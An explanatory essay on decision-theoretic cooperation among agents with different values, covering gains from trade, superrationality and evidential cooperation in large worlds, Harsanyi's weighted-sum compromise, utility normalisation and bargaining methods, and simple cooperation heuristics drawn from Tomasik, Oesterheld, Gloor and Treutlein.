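# Simple rules for cooperation between agents with different values

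## Why agents with different values gain by cooperating

In economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of some aim, such as a person, a charity or a government. Its *value system* is what it ultimately wants to bring about, which may be selfish (getting rich) or moral (sparing animals from pain). Theorists represent a value system by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The scale is arbitrary because multiplying all the numbers by a hundred wouldn't change the agent's choices.

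Agents with different values compete for money, votes and attention, but they seldom want exactly opposite things, so there is room for bargains. *Gains from trade* are what each party gets from cooperating beyond what it would get if everyone pursued only their own aims. For example, two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch gain by swapping. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) points out that people with different moral views can strike similar bargains, with each side judging the result better by its own morality. In theory, a group of such agents would do best if they all maximised a shared *compromise utility function*, a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, so a handful of writers have proposed simple rules instead, called *cooperation heuristics*, such as helping others whenever doing so barely sets back one's own aims.

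Much of the gain from cooperation arises because most agents care far more about some parts of their aims than about others. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements competing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats have to go. Each side scores total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and they are evenly matched, so a fight to the finish has an expected value of 50 to each. The welfarists could instead agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists will miss least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, and keeping some of every species. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning outright. Both sides would then get 60 for certain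 instead of an even chance of 100 or 0.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on diminishing returns. Each side can satisfy its most important wishes first, so what it gives up afterwards matters less to it. An agent with increasing returns would rather gamble than compromise. If it values a quantity of matter *M* at *M*², a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2, while getting half for certain is worth only *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

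### The Emacs and Vi clubs

The ecologists and the welfarists can agree on terms. Often, though, the parties decide separately, and then each can reason its way out of the gain without making any slip in the arithmetic. Tomasik shows how in a second essay, *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), with an example that he made silly on purpose so as not to name real groups. (The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute concerned with reducing suffering, hosts this essay and most of the other writing on the subject.)

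A university holds a fair for altruists with different values. One club promotes the text editor Emacs, another promotes its rival, Vi, and each considers the other's editor harmful to the world. Somebody has to organise the publicity, tables and refreshments, and each club must decide whether to spend its preparation time on that or on its own booth. The clubs measure success by email signups, and each subtracts half a point for every signup its rival gets because it thinks the rival does harm.

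An hour of general organising draws more visitors and brings 10 new signups to each club. An hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and the rival none. So the Emacs club estimates that an hour of organising is worth 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 points and an hour on the booth is worth 15, and it chooses the booth. Picking the option with the most value per hour or per dollar is the ordinary method, and it works well enough when a charity compares two programmes for handing out bed nets. Tomasik describes such problems as one-player games against the environment, but at the fair the rival club is a second player with the same options and the same numbers.

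If both clubs organise, each gets 20 signups. If both keep to their booths, each gets 15. If only one organises, it gets 10 and its rival gets 25. Subtracting half of the rival's signups from each club's own gives the following payoffs, with the Emacs club's first.

| | Vi club organises | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs club organises** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs club works on its booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

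Whatever the Vi club does, the Emacs club gets 10 more points by working on its booth (20 instead of 10, or 7.5 instead of −2.5). The same is true for the Vi club. So both clubs work on their booths and score 7.5 each, when they could have scored 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better to "defect" whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

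The estimate of 15 against 5 is correct, but it covers only what a club's own hour does for that club. A club that moves an hour from the booth to the organising loses 10 points. The other club gains 12.5 points, because it gets 10 more signups and its rival gets 5 fewer. If both clubs move their hour, each loses 10 points from its own move and gains 12.5 from the other's, which accounts for the whole gain of 2.5 points. Neither club will find this gain by looking only at its own hour.

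The clubs would end up in the same place even if they were indifferent to each other, because the raw signups also form a prisoner's dilemma. Each club gets more signups by defecting, whether the other cooperates (25 rather than 20) or defects (15 rather than 10), but each does better if both cooperate (20) than if both defect (15).

Tomasik's main solution is that agents seldom interact only once. The fair may be held again next year, and a club that left all the organising to its rival can expect the rival to remember. Cooperation that benefits an agent through its effects on others, such as through reciprocity or reputation, is *ordinary cooperation*, which writers in this field also call "causal" cooperation. These effects give the clubs a good reason to help with the tables, but much less reason if the fair will never recur and nobody will hear what they did.

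### Superrationality and the donation game

Some decision theorists hold that cooperating can be rational even in a single round, with no reward or punishment to follow. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld explains why with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with a C or a D without consulting the others. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives the player who sent it $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. The players also learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think similarly about strange problems like this one.

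If *k* of the other nineteen players choose C, a player gets 2*k* dollars for choosing C and 2*k* + 5 for choosing D, so D is always $5 better. If everyone chooses D, each player gets $5. If everyone chooses C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A player does best, with $43, by choosing D while everyone else chooses C, and gets nothing if she is the only one to choose C.

Now suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, sitting in identical rooms with identical letters. Her reply does not cause theirs, but if the copies decide deterministically, they will all give the same reply as she does. She therefore cannot get $43 or $0, and is in effect choosing between $38 and $5. Oesterheld then gradually loosens the assumption that the copies are exact. One copy has forgotten some childhood memory, and another reads the letter in a different typeface. Such differences barely affect the reasoning,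 so the replies will almost certainly still agree. As the players grow less alike, a player's own choice becomes weaker evidence about the others' choices, but with these payoffs the evidence need not be very strong. Choosing C costs her $5, so it pays if she should expect over 2.5 more Cs from the other nineteen when she chooses C than when she chooses D.

*Superrationality* means cooperating because agents who reason as you do will probably make the same choice. Hofstadter coined the word in 1983, and the "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", not to exceptional intelligence. He answered the charge of magical thinking with a comparison to arithmetic. Pupils who divide 507 by 13 do not choose the answer, and all who divide correctly get 39. Many philosophers still reject the argument because they think only an action's effects should count in its favour.

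Even Oesterheld expects little from superrationality between people on Earth. It works only when a player's own choice gives her new evidence about what the others will do, and people usually have better evidence about how their neighbours behave. In one of his variations, a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells the player, before she posts her card, that eighteen of the other nineteen will choose D. Her own choice of C would then give her next to no new evidence about the others, and the case for sending it collapses, or at least becomes much more complicated.

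Oesterheld proposes applying the argument to a far larger population. The universe probably extends well beyond the part that anyone can observe, and he uses "multiverse" for any theory on which it is large enough to contain a great many agents. Some of them presumably reason about problems like the donation game just as people here do, but want quite different things. No message can pass between the regions, so nobody can bargain or retaliate. But an agent who takes the others' values into account gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, some of them in places where they can serve its values. This is *multiverse-wide cooperation*, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. It also assumes that how agents reason about decisions is largely independent of what they value. Otherwise, agents who reason alike would all have the same aims and nothing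 to trade. They must care about how the world turns out, including in regions they will never reach, and not just about their own conduct or states of mind. They also need some idea of what the others value and some power to promote it, and everyone must benefit when everyone does so. Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (2017), a shorter introduction to Oesterheld's idea, singles out the assumption that one's own decision can predict the decisions of agents with other goals, and calls it far from trivial.

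### Cooperation heuristics

Gloor named these simple rules "cooperation heuristics" in a sequel, *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018). ("MSR" is short for multiverse-wide superrationality, the older name of ECL.) A cooperation heuristic is a rule that approximates the compromise utility function well enough for the purpose at hand. Modeling everybody's values in detail before each decision would take too much effort, given how unreliable the answers would be. His example is to perform actions that "benefit the value systems of other superrational cooperators considerably" when doing so requires little sacrifice, and to avoid hurting those value systems for small gains.

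Oesterheld describes a case in which such a rule gives a clear answer. An agent who wants only to reduce suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. Reducing it further would add 1 to her utility. With the same effort she could create a society of happy people who make art and do science, which would add 100 to the utility of agents elsewhere who care about such things. (Oesterheld sets aside the difficulty of comparing utilities across agents.) Meanwhile, an art lover in another part of the multiverse lives among plenty of art and a great deal of misery. More work on her own aim would also achieve little, but she could relieve much of the misery with little effort. If both follow the rule, each gives up a little progress on her own aim where she lives and gains much more elsewhere.

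The other two examples are less favourable. In the donation game, choosing C costs $5 and gives the other players $38 between them, so a player could reasonably take the rule to mean she should cooperate. At the fair, a club that spends an hour organising loses 10 points, half the best possible score of 20, and its rival gains 12.5. A club that helped only when it had little to lose would probably stay at its booth, and if its rival did the same, each would miss out on the 2.5 points it could have gained by cooperating. Gloor concedes that the rule is very vague and that the gains would be far from maximal even if everyone followed it. However, the rule is easy to follow and unlikely to go wrong.

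He also remarks that without the word "superrational" the rule would be sensible for people who have no interest in distant worlds and want to get along with others for all the normal reasons. Tomasik had recommended nearly the same rule in 2014, mainly because of reciprocity, reputation and social norms. So one can accept the rule without accepting the multiverse. Superrationality, if it works, might add a reason to go further than the rule requires and give other people's values more weight than ordinary prudence would justify.

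Oesterheld traces the basic argument for superrationality to the philosophical literature of 1977 and 1981, a few years before Hofstadter named it. Tomasik wrote his two essays in 2013 and 2014, and Ord's article on moral trade appeared in 2015. Oesterheld arrived at the multiverse-wide version after a conversation with Gloor about decision theory, and first published his paper on 10 August 2017. Gloor's post on cooperation heuristics followed on 3 January 2018. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) later gave a formal treatment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), which the institute has since extended, lists further pieces up to 2025. According to its current version, ECL is not one of the institute's research priorities.

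Gloor wrote the 2018 post for internal discussion. He describes it as "half-baked and unpolished" and "highly speculative". He says he worked out the practical advice as an exercise in what would follow from certain assumptions, without being convinced that people should act on it.

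## The ideal compromise and why it cannot be computed

A rule like "help others when you give up little by doing so" is a substitute for the compromise utility function. It isn't obvious that a compromise has to be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, since agents could instead take turns or always favour whoever is worst off. The argument for a sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

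### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

Suppose every agent ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The compromise has to rank gambles in the same way and meet one further condition: if everyone likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, it must rank P at least as high as Q. According to Harsanyi's theorem, the compromise utility function, u*, must then have the form

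u* = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first agent's utility function, w₁ is its weight, and so on for all n agents. None of the weights needs to be negative.

Always favouring the worst-off agent breaks the condition. Suppose two agents can either have a utility of 0.4 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Each expects 0.5 from the coin, so both prefer it. But one of them will end up with 0 however the coin lands, so a compromise that scores each outcome by its worst-off agent picks the certain 0.4, even though both agents prefer the coin. A compromise that adds the utilities picks the coin, because its total is 1 and the certain option's is 0.8.

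Oesterheld considers the condition weak. He notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained an error, but others have since published correct ones. The theorem leaves the weights almost entirely open. Even an agent who gives her own utility function a weight of 1 and everybody else's a weight of 0 meets the condition. The theorem also assumes that the agents agree about probabilities. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that if the agents disagree, the group's preferences cannot both be coherent and follow every preference that all the agents share.

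### Why everyone needs the same weights

An agent could accept the theorem and still give her own values some extra weight. Oesterheld argues that she would then miss gains from trade. He imagines two agents in symmetrical positions, each of whom will at some point choose between taking x for herself and giving x + ε to the other, for some small positive ε. If both give, each ends up with x + ε instead of x. But if each counts her own utility 1.2 times as heavily as the other's, and x = 10 and ε = 1, each values keeping 10 at 12 and giving 11 at only 11. Both therefore keep the 10 and miss out on the extra 1. A smaller bias makes agents miss fewer trades, but an agent who counts herself *a* times as heavily as the other will still miss every trade in which ε is less than (*a* − 1)x.

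Oesterheld was only "moderately confident" that biased weights always waste something, and he had no formal proof. Treutlein supplied one in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* for agents whose contributions simply add up and whose options vary smoothly. (Where the options have sharp corners, agents can sometimes use slightly different weights without loss.)

One of his examples illustrates the reason. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's aims. Alice gets 1 point of utility for each unit they spend on her aims. Bob has diminishing returns, so he gets √(2y) when they spend a total of y units on his aims. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

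Now suppose they compromise with different weights, so Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's aims while Bob spends 3 on his own. Alice gets 9 + 2 = 11 and Bob gets √2 + √6, or about 3.86. If they each spent 2 units on Bob's aims instead, Alice would still get 11 but Bob would get 4. He gains because Alice had spent so little on his aims that another unit from her did more for him than another unit of his own. The waste disappears only when another unit would be worth the same to Bob whoever spent it, which happens when Alice and Bob maximise the same sum.

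An agent who uses impartial weights need not spend equal effort on everyone. Oesterheld points out that a value system can have a high weight and still hardly affect her decisions if she has little idea what it favours.

### When agents can act separately

Alice and Bob can each do their part without knowing what the other is doing because their contributions add up. In general, agent i's utility function *decomposes additively* if

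uᵢ = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ)

where a₁ is what the first agent does and uᵢ₁(a₁) is what this adds to agent i's utility, whatever the others do. If everyone's utility function decomposes like this, so does the weighted sum. The first agent then only has to maximise the part that depends on her own action, which is w₁u₁₁(a₁) + w₂u₂₁(a₁) + … + wₙuₙ₁(a₁).

Oesterheld considers this a natural assumption for agents in parts of the universe that never interact. On Earth, where people's actions often affect the results of what others do, it would be a severe restriction. Some values violate it even when agents never interact. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible overall, can add up what each region contributes, but for an average utilitarian, the effect of adding a happy person depends on how happy everyone else is. Oesterheld also imagines an agent who wants someone,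 somewhere, to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but doesn't care about a second proof. Whether working on a proof helps this agent depends on whether anyone else is already doing it.

When utility functions do not decompose, agents can agree completely on the compromise and still not know what to do. Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's puzzles to show this. Twenty people receive a letter from a trillionaire, and each may reply. If exactly five reply, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. The compromise utility function is the total amount of money won, which is maximised when exactly five people reply, but it does not determine which five. If all twenty think alike, the best they can do is each reply with probability 1/4, which gives them about a 20% chance of winning the money. A group that could talk beforehand would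 be certain to win it.

### Choosing a scale

Harsanyi defended the seemingly obvious solution, giving everyone equal weight, by appealing to an *original position*, in which an agent does not yet know which participant she will be. But equal weights are meaningful only once the utility functions are put on a common scale, and the scale of each function is arbitrary. People's preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that one person's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as another's for beer over vodka (an example from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord). Choosing a scale for each utility function is the same task as choosing its weight.

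Fleurbaey writes in *Fair Utilitarianism* that economists working on policy have often assumed that everyone has the same utility function, because nobody has a fully applicable recipe for comparing different ones. He calls this assumption unrealistic. One proposal for comparing utility functions, which goes back to Francis Edgeworth in 1881, is to treat the smallest difference that a person can notice as equally valuable for everyone.

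In Oesterheld's example, three players own cakes and have different tastes. They know each other's tastes but cannot communicate, and each must send the others their boxes of cakes before receiving any. In the table, s and v are the numbers of strawberry and vanilla cakes that a player ends up with.

| | Utility function | Owns at the start | Utility if nobody shares | After one possible redistribution | With the largest unweighted sum |
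|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | s + 2v | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Player 2** | 4s + v | 3 vanilla | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **Player 3** | s + v | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The redistribution gives player 1 one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 one strawberry cake, and player 3 two vanilla cakes, which leaves everyone better off than at the start. However, maximizing the unweighted sum of utilities would give each cake to whoever gets the most points from it. Player 2 would get both strawberry cakes and player 1 all four vanilla, so player 3 would lose even the cake she started with. Multiplying player 2's utility function by 100 wouldn't change her tastes, but she would then get every cake.

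Giving player 3 more weight does not solve the problem. If the others' weights are 1, she gets nothing while her weight is below 2. Between 2 and 4, she gets all the vanilla and player 1 gets nothing. At exactly 2, a vanilla cake adds the same amount to the sum whether player 1 or player 3 eats it, so every division of the vanilla between them gives the same sum. Oesterheld concludes that no weights reliably benefit all three players if they already know who owns what. This happens because a player's tenth slice is worth as much to her as her first, so a tiny change in the weights can move a whole flavour from one player to another. With diminishing returns like Bob's, the same change would move only a little cake.

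### Range, variance and equal gains

*Range normalisation* sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and her best to 1 before adding up the utilities. It doesn't work for an agent whose utility has no upper or lower limit, and Oesterheld argues that it also treats some agents badly. If one agent cares almost entirely about an outcome that is rarely attainable, and another sorts all outcomes into good and bad, ordinary decisions move the first agent's utility by a tiny fraction of the range and the second agent's by a large part of it, so the second agent gets her way nearly every time. Equal weights also don't reflect what each party contributes. A millionaire who joins a beggar on these terms spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return, so she has no reason to join.

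MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord have a similar objection. They write mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but she too has to combine different scales. In their example, she is 99% sure of a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the second theory as the ten billion lives are on the first. She therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001%. The essay *Comparing Utilities* adds that range normalisation rewards exaggeration, because an agent gains influence by claiming that everything is either perfect or worthless, or by coming to feel that way.

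*Variance normalisation* divides each utility function by its standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their average. All the functions then vary equally across the available options. Suppose one agent has a rare wish that only 1 option in 100 fulfils, while the other finds half of all options good and half bad. If both utility functions run from 0 to 1, their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5. After the division, fulfilling the rare wish is worth about 10 points to the first agent, and getting a good option instead of a bad one is worth 2 to the second. The first agent therefore wins on the few occasions when her wish is at stake. Gloor favours variance normalisation because it gives more weight to rare chances to help a value system that is hard to benefit.

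MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend variance normalisation as a way of giving every theory an "equal say". They picture each utility function as a point in space, with one axis for each option. A function that scores all options the same lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice. The further a function lies from the diagonal, the more influence it has, and this distance is proportional to its standard deviation. They also treat the theories as voters and consider how much the decision improves, by a theory's own standard, when that theory's share of the vote rises slightly. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement equal for all theories. Their conclusion is tentative, because other ways of measuring distance or voting power favour other methods, including range normalisation.

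To apply the method, one also has to decide which options to count. Counting only those in the decision at hand is fairly easy, but it can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and it treats every decision as equally important to everyone. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to count all the options an agent might ever face. They admit that people will often have very little idea where a given option falls among all of these. This doesn't trouble them much because they want to define the right choice, not provide a way to find it.

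Oesterheld considers variance normalisation promising, but he starts instead from the requirement that the compromise should give everyone the same expected gain. This at least gives everyone a reason to join. It still involves comparing utilities, but a mistake in the comparison would only divide the gains unevenly, not leave someone with a loss. He admits that the requirement is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what to measure each agent's gain against, such as a world with no compromise or the same compromise without that agent. The gains should probably also reflect how much each value system contributes. Otherwise, an agent whose values are very common could stay out and still benefit from the participation of others who share them.

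### Choosing the outcome before the weights

Treutlein objects to any method that chooses a compromise by normalising utility functions. He argues that rational agents will refuse to take part unless they expect to gain, and that giving everyone an equal say does not guarantee a gain. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 point so that player 2 gains 3. Both utility functions have the same variance, so the normalised sum favours the sacrifice, and player 1 ends up with −1 instead of 0.

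This example is weaker than it looks because zero is the best result player 1 can get under any arrangement, so no compromise could have benefited her. Treutlein's own model excludes such cases by assuming that everybody can gain.

Alice and Bob provide a better test because both can gain. Suppose Alice's utility function has weight 1 and Bob's has weight w. Each of them spends resources on Bob until another unit would add only 1/w to his utility, which happens when each has spent w²/2 units on him. Alice then gets 15 − w² and Bob gets 2w. Treutlein works out the first and last rows of the following table, and the others follow from the same formulas. The variance row assumes that all ways of dividing the resources are equally likely.

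| How they set Bob's weight | Bob's weight | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Range normalisation | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Variance normalisation | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 |
| Equal gains | 2.03 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Alice and Bob both gain if Bob's weight is between about 1.58 and 2.24. Equal weights leave Bob worse off than he would be without cooperation, and variance normalisation does the same to Alice. So Treutlein's objection holds even when both could gain from trade. Both do gain under range normalisation here, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

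Treutlein proposes choosing the outcome directly, using bargaining theory. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. It never leaves anyone with a loss. It also doesn't depend on the scales, because doubling all of Bob's numbers doubles every product, so the same outcome is still best. The equal-gains row does depend on them. If Bob's numbers were twice as large, Alice's gain would rise from 0.89 to 1.33. Alice and Bob can still maximise a weighted sum, but they choose the outcome first and work out the weight of 1.92 from it. The same method gives the three cake owners about 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92, so all three gain.

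Agents who cannot communicate must also independently choose the same solution. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it is simple and economists have derived it from several sets of plausible conditions. He acknowledges that this is an unproven judgement about psychology.

His model leaves two problems open. The first is what to count as the outcome without an agreement. It could be everyone pursuing their own aims, but agents might also threaten to do something worse to get better terms. The second is that some participants may do better by leaving the group. In one of his examples, players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution for the whole group gives them 4.33 each and player 3 5.67, although player 3 can do little for them in return. Even without these problems, finding the largest product would require knowing every outcome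 the group could bring about and what each is worth to every member.

### When to fix the weights

The best weights can also change as agents learn more. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each get two buttons for a cake machine and may press only one. The first button sends a cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends the other agent a cake that is 20% larger. The machine makes only one flavour, either strawberry or vanilla, and the agents will learn which when they get the buttons. Agent 1 gets 2 points from a strawberry cake and 1 from a vanilla cake, and agent 2 has the opposite tastes.

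Before they know the flavor, the agents' positions are symmetrical, so equal weights seem fair. Suppose the machine makes vanilla. With equal weights, all the cake should go to agent 2, who likes vanilla more. She keeps her own and receives the larger one from agent 1, which gives her 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 points and leaves agent 1 with nothing. If each had kept a cake, agent 1 would have got 1 point and agent 2 would have got 2.

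Agent 1 might now ask for new weights, and doubling hers would make a vanilla cake count equally for both. Each would then send the larger cake to the other, so agent 1 would get 1.2 points and agent 2 would get 2.4. Both would do better than without cooperation. But if each flavour is equally likely, an agent can expect 2.2 points from fixing equal weights beforehand, 1.8 from resetting them afterwards and 1.5 from not cooperating. Both agents therefore have an interest in committing early, although one of them will regret it.

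Decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if she sticks to the policy she would have chosen before learning such facts, even if she never explicitly promised to. Gloor compares this to two brothers sharing a pizza. Before knowing who will be hungrier, they might both prefer to give the hungrier one more than half. Choosing a rule before knowing one's position also guards against bias. But Gloor doubts that people can keep to such a policy once they know they are on the losing side. He also doubts that they were ever really ignorant of their position. Most people already have some idea whether their values would do well out of the arrangement. If someone commits because she expects to win, she has no reason to think that those who expect to lose will do the same. Oesterheld expects the weights to change little in practice, since shifting them much would require reliable knowledge about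 the multiverse as a whole.

### Gloor's ideal procedure

According to Gloor, an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would form a weighted sum of all participants' utility functions, choose weights that give everyone the same expected gains if everyone adopts the sum, and then maximise it. Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the weights. Gloor divides that task into five steps, which would still give only an approximate answer.

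The reasoner begins by listing every participant's value system and ranking the most promising projects for each one in every situation a participant might face. She would need to know what all these agents want, but Oesterheld notes that people cannot formally describe even their own goals. Some value systems are also much easier to discover than others. Gloor expects many agents to know simple ones such as utilitarianism, but few to know values peculiar to one place. An agent in a world where everyone shares the same values would have hardly any evidence about what other values exist.

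Next, she looks for packages of projects that two value systems would both prefer to the projects on their separate lists, and substitutes those packages. The amount of thinking required now becomes a serious obstacle. Three value systems form 3 pairs, but three hundred form 44,850, and she would still have to consider larger groups. Gloor thinks it would be best to include everyone if computing power were infinite. When it is limited, studying an obscure value system takes time that could have gone into helping a familiar one.

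She then draws up a preliminary sum, weighting each value system by how common it is among the participants and how much influence its supporters have. Nobody has this data for the multiverse. Even with perfect data, she would need a common scale to add the utility functions.

The fourth step is to predict what all the participants will do when they try to follow the preliminary sum, including their mistakes, and to total the results for each value system. The participants differ in resources and expertise, and some would have to change their plans much more than others. Those whose aims clash with their neighbours' may think about cooperation more often and so discover the idea sooner. These differences also make it less clear that the participants face similar enough decisions for one agent's choice to be evidence about another's. Gloor answers that they can still share a general policy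 for choosing rules, even if the policy leads them to act quite differently.

Finally, she adjusts the weights with a fair bargaining solution until every value system receives roughly equal benefits, measured after variance normalisation. Without this step, participants would try only to create the most total value and would neglect anyone who was hard to help. But each adjustment changes what the participants will do, so she has to repeat the predictions. She also has to settle which bargaining solution is fair and whether variance is the right measure of benefit. Treutlein's objection to normalisation applies here too.

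Gloor tells his readers "please don't even try!" and offers a much simpler procedure for practical use. Oesterheld thinks cooperation doesn't need a formal solution. Most people have never studied game theory, yet their sense of fairness is good enough for most negotiations. A formal solution would not be enough anyway, because agents who can describe each other's values only vaguely will have to settle for a vague compromise.

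## The rules that have been proposed

Oesterheld offers seven informal rules in place of a formal solution, ordered from the weakest implications to the strongest. He notes that the rules overlap a good deal and that some of the milder ones are for people who do not fully accept multiverse-wide cooperation.

Each rule copies one feature of the compromise utility function and leaves out the rest. For example, suppose an agent with values A can carry out one of four projects, which also affect two other value systems, B and C. All gains are on a common scale, and the fair weights are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C because A has the most supporters and C the fewest.

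| Project | Gain to A | Gain to B | Gain to C | Weighted sum | Weighted sum if C counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's own favourite** | 10 | 0 | −4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| **Shared project** | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| **B's speciality** | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| **Rare opening for C** | 1 | 0 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

An agent who considered only her own values would choose her favourite, but the shared project has the largest weighted sum. If C's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to make up for C being hard to benefit, the rare opening has by far the largest sum. The rules are for agents who can roughly estimate the gains but cannot work out the weights.

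### Helping when it is cheap

Tomasik's rule is to help other value systems significantly when this takes only a small sacrifice, and to give up small gains that would significantly harm them. The rule applies more strongly to more powerful value systems. If a value system's supporters are defecting, one should stop helping them.

Oesterheld's mildest rule is almost the same. If a resource is only mildly useful to an agent but very valuable to another prominent value system, she should make sure it goes to that value system. She should also avoid harming prominent value systems for a comparatively small gain.

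The rule works without weights because they hardly matter when one side gains far more than the other loses. If A loses 1 point by helping and B gains 100, the weighted sum rises as long as B's weight is more than a hundredth of A's. The user only has to know that the gain is far larger than the loss. Tomasik's remark about power and Oesterheld's word "prominent" are crude substitutes for weights that reflect each value system's resources.

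In the table, the agent loses 3 points by switching from her favourite to the shared project, while B gains 6 and C gains 5. Whether she should switch depends on whether 3 points out of 10 is a small loss, and the rule sets no threshold. She would never choose the rare opening, because losing 9 points out of 10 is clearly not a small loss, although the opening's weighted sum is also higher than her favourite's. An agent who follows this rule will seldom make a sacrifice that lowers the weighted sum, but she will miss many that would raise it.

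In one of his own applications of the rule, Tomasik suggests that people who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept other people's ambitions to colonise space, provided the colonisers work harder to reduce the suffering this would involve. Those who want colonisation should in turn put more effort into making it humane and well governed, and less into making it likely. Their side of the bargain fits the rule well because they can still have their colonies. Accepting colonisation is harder to justify as a small concession, because someone who expects it to multiply suffering may think that accepting it is about the largest sacrifice she could make.

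The rule to stop helping defectors comes from repeated games, in which an agent who keeps helping an exploiter will be worse off than one who stops. The compromise utility function, which includes a term for every participant, has no such rule. Tomasik gives Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with the Republicans as an example of what to avoid. In Tomasik's account, the Democrats repeatedly made concessions and got nothing in return.

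Following this instruction requires recognising defections, which Tomasik points out is often difficult with governments and large organisations. The effects of a policy change can be diffuse and hard to measure, and an apparent concession may be something the organisation was going to do anyway. Starting out suspicious can itself lead the other side to defect, so he recommends trying a cooperative gesture first.

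In Oesterheld's version, superrational cooperation, an agent may help others whose choices don't resemble its own. It may help someone who could never return the favour, and benefit from someone it could never help. According to Oesterheld, the case for cooperating depends on how many agents' choices correlate with the agent's own, however many others defect. So the same rule can require different behaviour towards someone who doesn't return help, depending on why one follows the rule.

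### Rare opportunities

Oesterheld's next rule is that value systems that are hard to benefit should "perhaps" get a disproportionate share of attention when an opportunity to help them arises. An agent who only does favours that require little sacrifice will neglect these value systems, which would leave their supporters little reason to join the compromise.

This imitates adjusting the weights to give everyone similar gains. The rare opening and the shared project have the same weighted sum when C's weight is about 0.25, so a small increase in that weight is enough to make the opening the best choice.

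The case for the rule is clearer over a series of decisions. Suppose the agent makes ten choices, and the shared project is available every time but the rare opening only once. If she always chooses the shared project, A gains 70 points, B gains 60 and C gains 10. If she takes the rare opening once and the shared project the other nine times, A gains 64, B gains 54 and C gains 29. This almost triples C's gain and reduces A's and B's gains by no more than a tenth.

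The user needs to know how often C gets an opportunity like this, and she can't tell from this decision. Across these four projects, C's gains vary the most, with a standard deviation of 9.3, compared with 4.2 for A and 3.9 for B, so applying variance normalisation to this decision alone would reduce C's influence relative to the others. C deserves extra weight only if it usually has little at stake. Someone who sees only one decision could easily confuse a value system that is hard to help with one that merely makes large demands.

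She also has to notice the opportunity. Gloor warns that rare or hard-to-benefit value systems may gain nothing unless a rule is sensitive enough to detect when an agent is in a good position to help them. He finds it hard to make a rule both simple and sensitive. An agent who has never thought about what C's supporters want will probably not recognise a chance to give them 20 points.

### Cancelling opposed efforts

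When two groups want opposite things, helping one means hurting the other. Oesterheld proposes that if superrational cooperators disagree about an issue and each side has roughly the same number of supporters or the same resources, neither side should act on its view.

This follows from the weighted sum. Suppose a new law would be worth g to one group and −g to the other, and the groups have weights w₁ and w₂. The law would add (w₁ − w₂)g to the sum, which is zero if the weights are equal. In that case, passing the law and blocking it are equally good for the compromise, so any money spent on either is wasted.

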